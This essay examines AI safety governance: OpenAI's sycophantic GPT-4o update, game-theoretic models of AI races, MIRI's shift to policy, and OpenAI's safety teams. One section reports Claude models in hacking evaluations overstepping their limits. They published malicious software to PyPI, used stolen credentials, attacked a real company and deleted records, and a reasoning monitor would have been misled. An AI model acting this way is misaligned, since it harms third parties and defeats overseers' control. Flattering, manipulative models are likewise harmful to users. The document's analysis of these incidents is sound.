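Suppose that a safe version of a system costs 30 per cent more than an unsafe one, and that developers will pay at most 10 per cent more. Technical researchers could solve this alone by cutting the extra cost to 10 per cent, and a government could solve it alone with fines large enough to make developers pay the full 30. The two kinds of work are then substitutes, and it makes sense to choose the cheaper. But if researchers can cut the extra cost only to 20 per cent, and the government can raise what developers will pay only to 20, both are needed before developers will choose the safe version, so the two kinds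 of work are complements.

The same research can therefore be redundant or essential depending on how much progress the other field has made, and nobody currently knows how much either has made. Some technical work supports governance more directly. A reliable way to check what a rival is training would make it easier for companies or countries to agree on limits, and a convincing demonstration of danger would give them a reason to try. Better alignment can also increase the need for governance if, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue, it makes a model more useful to people who want to cause harm.

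### The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the ChatGPT model GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The technical failure occurred in training, where OpenAI combines several reward signals to rate a model's answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had tested this and the other changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement. Together, they seem to have weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

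The organisational failure was in the decision to release the model. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because its standard tests looked good and people in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI used tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to stop a launch.

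OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The restoration took about a day. OpenAI also promised to treat this kind of behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

This was largely a failure of implementation, since the company knew about the risk and had people who could have built a test. It is weaker evidence that competition causes such failures, because OpenAI does not mention any rival, though a company might not admit to such pressure. The trial counts against the idea that customers will make companies adopt safe methods, because customers seemed to like the version OpenAI had to withdraw.

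### The Claude models that reached the internet

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. An outside partner had built the tests, in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public products.

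In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free disposable email address and used it to publish malicious software in PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the software, and Mythos 5 used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records.

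Anthropic at first treated the three incidents described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) as something close to operational failures, and said the models appeared to have believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had instead concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that allowed them to carry on.

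Anthropic reached this view partly by re-running Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning would have misled the monitor into treating the systems as simulated.

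The models' conduct and the weakness of some methods for detecting it were technical failures, while the open connection, instructions that did not specify which systems the models could attack, and slow detection were organisational. Anthropic did not find one January incident until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. It has since set stricter requirements for outside partners and asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to investigate independently.

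Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet. That is probably true, but the misconfiguration is not the whole explanation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Isolation can also fail, since OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

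No one had solved the technical problem in either company's case, so these events do not directly test the claim that a solution would go unused. But both companies failed to apply precautions they already understood, and nothing in their accounts suggests that a rival forced them to. Ordinary haste and oversights may matter as much as the competition described in the third premise.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

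Anthropic cites the incidents as one reason to pace the development of the most capable AI in a coordinated, verifiable way, so that safety research has time to keep up. Coordination would ease competitive pressure, because a company loses less by waiting if its rivals wait too. But antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products, since such agreements usually harm customers.

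In 2026 this became a public dispute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued both companies, along with Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers regard the leaders' public support for an AI slowdown as an unlawful agreement, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

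Amodei and Altman may both be right, but about different kinds of work. A company can test its own models more carefully, or publish a safety method for others to use, without making a deal with anyone. A joint promise to delay new models is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Public remarks in favour of slowing down are not obviously such a promise, and the subscribers have so far only made an allegation. Still, the prospect of a long lawsuit could discourage companies from discussing even harmless cooperation.

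## Models of races in which safety measures exist but go unused

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can be used to check the argument that competition can stop developers from using safety measures they already have. Many later researchers have started from the AI race model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Under most changes to the model's assumptions, the basic danger remains but the conclusion about secrecy no longer holds.

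### The 2013 model

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

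The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. If µ is 1, a team can make up the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions, but if µ is 10, doing so gains it very little.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore depends on how bad the disaster would be as well as on how much the teams dislike each other. For example, a team that thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad for it as losing has an enmity of 0.1.

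Every team can choose complete safety (s = 1). If they all did, there would be no disaster and each would still have the same chance of winning. Any disaster in the model therefore happens because a team chose less than complete safety when complete safety was available.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own, so the teams all face the same decision and choose the same safety level s. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this state of ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

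To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than losing, because a safe win is worth e more than a rival's safe win, and the winner's AI is safe with probability s. The gain is therefore εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

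se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

This holds when µ is below en. When µ is higher, every team chooses complete safety.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent. Each of the two teams can expect a payoff of 0.25, when it could have expected 0.5 if both had been fully safe. Neither can fix this alone, because a team that becomes more careful by itself mainly makes its rival more likely to win. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing only its own.

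Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the two teams' risk to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects.

### What the teams know about each other

If each team instead knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), which is x/2 for two teams with e = 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they seldom win anyway, so they lose little by making a win less safe. The more capable team still wins. With two teams and µ = 1, the winner's capability averages two thirds and its safety level one third, so the risk is 67 per cent.

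If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and e = 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing just under 0.3. The leader has to cut its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth it to the rival, which happens when the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, here 0.2. The average gap between two teams is one third when µ = 1, so the risk is again 67 per cent.

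The formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams, µ and e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, µ = 10, e = 1 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

In this model, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to judge when skipping safety measures would improve their chances of winning. A team has a reason to take that risk if it knows that it is weak or that its rival is just ahead. A team that knows neither has to act as if it were average.

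Full openness can be worse than knowing only one's own capability, as the last row shows. When skill matters a lot, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With full openness, the best team takes risks whenever the second-best is close to it in capability. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability, because it is less likely that all of them are weak. In the last row's conditions, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent.

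These results might seem to favour secrecy. But they depend on the team with the higher score always winning, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption for a race between two states. They add a number m, called decisiveness, for how reliably a better score wins. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

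e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where the e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10 and over 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the 2013 one.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because competitors gain more by cutting corners. Decisiveness also changes the effect of openness. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9, full openness is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, close rivals gain too little from undercutting each other, while a state that is far behind can still see, because of openness, that a gamble is not worth it. They conclude that openness is safer early in research, when luck matters most, and secrecy is safer near the end.

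Their historical example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and American planners, who thought they were far behind, rushed to build their own. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits, but the authors chose it and three others to illustrate the model, so these examples do not test it. The missile race was also mainly about the number of missiles each state built, rather than the care taken in building them, which is the model's subject.

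### When states can wait

A team in the 2013 model chooses once and cannot wait for better safety methods. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper listed on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, models two states that can delay using a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon, until they understand it better.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in every round it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait or use any version of the technology it knows how to build. Using a version means building it and trying to gain a military or political advantage with it. The attempt can win the race, cause a disaster for both states, or achieve nothing, in which case the game continues. A state's most powerful version is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 2 can choose the less powerful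 version instead, which it understands better. A state that waits long enough will reach level 3, where it has mastered the technology and can use it without any risk, but its rival may win first.

This model can produce risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. In one example, Stafford and colleagues set enmity at 0.3, start one state at level 2 and the other at level 1, and vary the chance that a single attempt with a state's most powerful version causes a disaster. The states change their behaviour when that chance is about 17 per cent and again at about 20 per cent.

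The last column below is the total chance that the race ends in disaster. It is calculated from the example's other settings, which include a 5 per cent risk for each use of the safer version and a 25 per cent chance per round of moving up a level.

| Risk per attempt | What the states do | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the safer version | about 4% |
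| 18% | The leader uses the safer version and the laggard waits; if it catches up, both use their most powerful version | about 9% |
| 16% | Both always use their most powerful version | about 17% |
| 10% | The same | about 11% |
| 6% | The same | about 6% |

If engineers cut the risk per attempt from 22 to 16 per cent, the total risk would therefore roughly quadruple, because the states would stop waiting. Once both states always use their most powerful version, they cannot become any less cautious, so any further safety improvement lowers the total risk. But in this example, the total risk is still higher when the risk per attempt is 6 per cent than when it is 22 per cent.

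The exact figures depend on invented settings, so the table can't be used to find the thresholds for a real technology. The figures are also best cases, because Stafford and colleagues look at the least dangerous equilibrium when the game has more than one. The general pattern is more robust, since they also found it when they added more states, when a disaster hurt only the state that caused it, and when no level of knowledge was completely safe.

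Lower enmity never increases the total risk in these best cases, but it makes safety improvements more likely to backfire. States that don't much mind losing are already careful, so they have more caution to give up. Better safety is more likely to help between bitter rivals, who may already be using their most dangerous versions.

The option to wait also changes which races are dangerous. In the 2013 model with full openness, the closest races are the most dangerous. In this model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader if enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance. A laggard behind a clear leader gambles on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

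Stafford and colleagues do not recommend giving up safety research. They suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states prefer it. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have avoided partly for fear of terrible mistakes. A modest safety improvement might persuade them to go ahead while serious risks remain.

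This advice is hard to follow because researchers rarely know how close a government is to changing its mind, and large improvements usually build on small published ones. It applies mainly to systems that their owners are still holding back. If a company is already selling its most powerful model, making that model safer is unlikely to lead the company to take new risks.

### How much depends on the assumptions

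All three models assume a single winner. This assumption suits a technology that gives its first owner lasting power over everyone else, but it is doubtful for ordinary AI products, where several companies can make money at once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefit of winning may be overestimated even for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If coming second is not so bad, enmity is lower and teams have less reason to neglect safety. However, companies act on what they believe the prize is, so the models could still describe a race for a prize that doesn't exist.

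The models also include only one possible disaster, which hurts everyone equally and ends the race. Real accidents are often smaller, and companies may learn from them. However, the 2013 model may understate the danger because it counts only the winner's precautions, although a losing team can cause a disaster during its own tests. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser contribute to the danger, both states became less careful, because each got less of the benefit of its own precautions.

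*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they race. If they think the catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing is in each state's own interest, even if the other races. If they think it would be less bad, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so, and if they think it would be less bad still, both race. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are limited at present but improving, and cite open letters and opinion polls. These show that the public and many researchers are worried, but not that governments have changed what they want. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause.

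In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, firms put more into speed and less into safety when more of them compete, as in most versions of the 2013 model. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra money or computing power makes AGI both faster and safer when the number of firms is below this threshold, but more dangerous when it is above.

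Another assumption is that competitors calculate their best move correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but might lose everything if they had often played unsafe. The maximum chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

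The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people who liked risk would play less safely, but they found neither effect. In an analysis they had not planned, people were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so, which is the kind of spiral people worry about in AI races. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Among people who had just played safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis took account of first-round choices, and then barely (p = 0.048). Among those who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The experiment also had no shared disaster, so it did not test whether people would hold back to protect everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language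 models play the same game with more extreme strategies than people do.

The 2013 model and Emery-Xu and colleagues' model include no repeated interaction. Stafford and colleagues' model has many rounds but excludes strategies in which a state punishes its rival for earlier actions. Real companies watch each other for years and can respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If either firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

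Whether the firms hold back depends on how fast the danger of disaster builds up. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the danger builds up more slowly than (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it builds up faster than (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable and the firms can keep to the pace of safety knowledge. Between these limits, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

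A lower risk of disaster therefore encourages racing, which is risk compensation again. But faster progress in safety encourages restraint, because firms that go no faster than safety research allows can then move more quickly. These effects suggest that the kind of safety research matters. Research that makes a reckless race a little less dangerous could encourage it, while research that lets careful firms move faster should make them more willing to stay careful.

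Fudenberg and Koh also find that openness helps, which is almost the opposite of the 2013 result. Firms hold back partly because each knows the other would respond if it sped up. If a firm can hide its new models for long enough, it can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. An outside evaluator who reports on unreleased models shortens the time a firm can hide them. This finding is more relevant to AI companies today than the 2013 result, since they already know a good deal about their rivals' released products but much less about the models those rivals are training.

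None of the three main models includes a regulator, but it is easy to add one to the 2013 model. Suppose a regulator fines a team an amount f if it takes no precautions at all, and proportionally less if it takes some. Cutting safety by ε then costs a team an extra εf, and teams that know no capabilities choose

s = (µ/e)(1/n + f)

up to a maximum of 1. With µ = 1, e = 1 and two teams, a fine worth half the prize removes all the risk. With five teams the fine has to be worth 80 per cent of the prize. The regulator also needs authority over every team and a way to measure each one's precautions before the race is over, which current tests of AI systems can do only roughly.

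## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: from technical research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, turned to governance because its leaders no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. For most of its history it had studied how to build AI far more intelligent than people without causing a catastrophe. Since 2023 its main aim has been to persuade governments and the public to stop anyone from building such AI until people know how to do it safely.

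### How the strategy changed

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, recounts what followed in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built a community of people interested in existential risk and careful reasoning. In 2013 it began to concentrate on "Agent Foundations", theoretical research on how an intelligent system reasons and makes decisions. In 2017 it moved towards alignment research with more engineering.

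In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that the research push of 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI cut back its alignment research from about that time, spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, and moved to policy and communication in 2023. Bourgon announced the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI had lost confidence in its research about two years before ChatGPT made AI risk a political subject, so public attention helps to explain why it chose policy, but not why it gave up on its main technical programme.

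Bourgon had promised in the announcement to continue the alignment programmes. But the Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024, because Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that its work would produce important results soon enough. According to MIRI's newsletter, the leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal status as a separate group with its own budget. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" it. He had been out of work for over a month and was asking readers for donations.

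By September 2026 Demski and several colleagues had moved to Resolution, an organisation that tries to use AI to speed up alignment research. MIRI had increased its communications staff from two at the start of 2024 to about seven at the end of 2025. It still paid for a little alignment research of its own. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026: $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research, a category that now covers most of its governance work.

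### The case for stopping first

MIRI's reasoning starts from its belief that little time is left. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence. They thought that aligning a system smarter than people would take far more understanding than anyone had, and that most of the field was either working on other problems or assuming away the hardest parts. If developers built such a system anyway, MIRI expected it to cause human extinction. The only option it saw was for nobody to build one until the science had caught up.

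MIRI had long believed this but had thought a worldwide halt so hard to achieve that even alignment research was more likely to succeed. Bourgon gives several reasons why it changed its mind in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some MIRI staff had expected, which suggested there was less time. The public also took the danger more seriously than staff had expected. Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader opened by asking everyone how likely they thought doomsday was.

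Bourgon still considered policy "very unlikely to save us", but thought everything else was even less likely to. The argument can therefore be right even if a halt is unlikely, as long as a technical solution is less likely. But both probabilities are guesses. The failure of MIRI's programme is good evidence against the approach it tried, but much weaker evidence against other groups' approaches. Outsiders also can't easily judge how good MIRI's attempt was, because for years it kept its research private by default, fearing that publication would help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

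In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024), MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, stated the goal as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Until they are willing, MIRI asks for an "off switch", a set of laws, institutions and controls on computing power that would let governments stop a dangerous project if they decided to. Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that an off switch would not mean shutting down all AI development.

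MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent, and Duleba wrote that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent, perhaps by copying human brains into computers, and leave alignment to these smarter people. One reader of the strategy post objected that copying a brain seems many decades away. If so, the halt would also have to last decades, unless ordinary researchers solved alignment first.

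The Oxford researchers asked what the world would still need if alignment succeeded, while MIRI asks what to do if it does not. Someone can accept both arguments. If researchers found a cheap and reliable way to align powerful AI, the Oxford concerns about malicious users, great-power war and permanent dictatorship would remain, but MIRI would lose its main reason for a halt. One defender of MIRI wrote under the strategy post that without the premise that alignment will come too late, "I'd indeed be much less gung-ho about government intervention." The arguments also support different laws. Requiring every developer to use the best available safety methods would largely address the Oxford concern that known methods go unused, but it would do little to address MIRI's concern, because MIRI thinks those methods are nowhere near good enough.

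### The Technical Governance Team

In 2024 MIRI set up a Technical Governance Team, which does technical research to help governments avoid catastrophe from AI. Much of its early work was answering official consultations, including one on whether developers should have to report their most advanced models and computing clusters to the US government. It also joined the working groups for the European Union's code of practice, where it tried to make the rules cover misalignment.

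The team's research agenda, by Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, covers more than misalignment. It lists four routes to catastrophe: people lose control of a powerful system, malicious groups misuse one, great powers go to war, or an authoritarian government makes its rule permanent. Barnett and Scher then compare four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

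- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries together build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous development, and probably use them later to stop work on the most capable systems.
- **US National Project:** the American government races to build superintelligence and to gain control over AI development in the rest of the world.
- **Light-Touch:** governments continue roughly as they have so far and leave companies to develop AI with little regulation.
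- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries hold back one another's AI projects by attacking them or threatening to.

They conclude that only the first avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. This conclusion depends heavily on their belief that no one can currently align superintelligence. A reader who thought a careful national project would probably succeed might prefer it to a halt, though the project could still provoke a war with a rival that feared losing. The safest outcome also may not be the best one to aim for, if the attempt is likely to fail and leave something worse than the alternatives.

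In November 2025 the team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft of how a halt might work under a coalition led by the United States and China. Coalition members would limit the computation anyone may use to train a model, and track AI chips to check that nobody exceeds the limit. People could still use today's AI for safe purposes. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Without that ban the limit would gradually stop working, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation.

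Countries might cheat on the agreement or refuse to join it. MIRI argues that a coalition does not need every country if it controls the advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible for projects that need huge numbers of the newest chips, but less so for a country that already has a large stock or can make its own. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today. They concede that progress in AI could make it less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

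### Researchers who disagree

Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement. She thought MIRI was best at research and should hire more people for experimental work, aimed at needs such as safety standards and ways to measure whether companies meet them. She expected convincing government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than hoping for major regulation within one to three years. As she expected, there is still no international halt almost three years later. MIRI partly followed her advice by creating the Technical Governance Team, whose research regulators can use, but MIRI spends more on outreach than on research.

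Others thought MIRI had given up on alignment too early. A reader of the strategy post estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the supposed medium for light, until Einstein showed that they did not need it. On this view, a solution could come suddenly, perhaps within ten years. The reader mainly wanted more funding for independent researchers. The chance of a sudden solution supports that, but it is a poor reason to rely on those researchers, since nobody can ensure that a breakthrough comes before the companies finish.

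A critic replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the change of strategy was probably harmful overall, because MIRI would fail in politics but succeed in putting people off technical research. Nobody has measured either effect. The warning shows why a halt and technical research depend on each other. Another critic made this point by saying that the goal should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment. On this measure, a ten-year halt in which nobody worked on alignment would achieve nothing. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and was open to more, but that its leaders had too little hope for Agent Foundations in particular.

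Jeremy Gillen, a member of the new team at Resolution, takes a position between MIRI and its critics. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, he ranks delaying or stopping the AI race above technical safety work, most of which he thinks will be of little use if superintelligence comes soon. He still works on the theory because somebody will need it if there is more time.

A different group of critics rejects MIRI's premise that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for that premise in their 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier, reviewing it in *Asterisk* magazine, objected that their conclusions had not changed since 2008 although the technology had changed completely. She pointed out that modern systems learn from human writing and may pick up human values from it. Duncan Sabien of MIRI replied, in the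 discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, that the argument had never depended on one kind of AI. He argued that any system able to do what people most want from it would be very hard to make safe, and that modern methods make this harder because nobody designs the system's inner workings directly.

Another participant answered that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "will kill everyone". An unsafe system might bargain with people or have no aims of its own. This seems right, and it matters for policy. A halt is worth almost any sacrifice if extinction is nearly certain. If the chance is 10 per cent, a halt may still be worthwhile, but governments would have to weigh it against delaying medicines and other benefits, and against the risk that a rival breaks the agreement.

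The research organisation RAND recommends that the United States avoid committing to any single course. According to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), RAND wants the government to invest in safety, learn what AI projects at home and abroad can do, and develop technology for verifying possible agreements, while trying to secure an American advantage. The verification technology would be part of MIRI's off switch, but an American lead would make other countries suspicious of an American proposal to stop.

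### MIRI in 2026

MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as it reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Together these gifts roughly tripled its reserves and settled, for now, its worry that donors who had funded alignment research might not fund policy work.

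A workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning accepted six papers from the governance team. MIRI also published a memo, updated in October, that collects statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures in favour of international cooperation on AI. The memo addresses the common argument against a halt that China would never agree to one, although general support for cooperation is a much weaker commitment than accepting inspectors.

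Most of MIRI's publicly visible work is communication. It started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and other subjects as well as extinction, hoping to reach people who would not otherwise listen. In 2024 Duleba ruled out investing in protests, but in June 2026 MIRI invited newsletter readers to register for a march in San Francisco against the AI race. In November it launched an advertising campaign, with plans to advertise in cinemas and outdoors in New York. A LessWrong user called rcc complained that the campaign's video neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it would be dangerous, and so mainly persuaded people that extinction is bad.

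MIRI reports that several members of the US Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but says it doesn't yet know how much of this will lead to action. Its less ambitious request, for an off switch, has gained some support from the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that alignment research and society could keep up. MIRI welcomed the statement and urged its readers to ask their representatives for an international halt. Anthropic had endorsed only having the option to slow or pause, which is much closer to having MIRI's off switch than to using it.

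## OpenAI: safety, preparedness and policy teams that were set up and dissolved

OpenAI's safety and policy researchers work for the company that builds and sells ChatGPT. They can influence a release far more directly than the researchers at Oxford or MIRI could, but managers can also move them to other work. Since May 2024 OpenAI has closed three teams that worked on the risks or effects of advanced AI, and it disputes a report that it closed a fourth.

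### The early policy research team

OpenAI had a policy team before it had a product to sell. Miles Brundage joined the team in 2018 from the Future of Humanity Institute, where he had led the report on malicious uses of AI, and later became head of policy research. According to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*, he worked mainly on how language models and AI agents affect society, how to regulate the most capable models, and compute governance (governing AI through the chips it needs).

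The team also helped decide how OpenAI released its models. In 2019 the company published GPT-2 in stages over nine months, smallest version first, so that researchers could look for misuse before the full model came out. Brundage later helped set up OpenAI's programme of outside red-teamers and produce its first system cards, which describe a new model's test results and known risks.

### Superalignment and Preparedness

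OpenAI created two more specialised teams in 2023. In July it announced Superalignment, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July.

The team's best-known experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system, as people would have to do with AI smarter than themselves. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. They also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own answer when it was confident. On language tasks, it performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but well below GPT-4 trained on correct answers.

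Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told reporters that it never received the promised fifth of computing power. Fortune (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research. OpenAI presented this as a way to integrate the work more deeply. Sutskever had also helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive for a few days in November 2023, so disagreement about safety may not fully explain the resignations.

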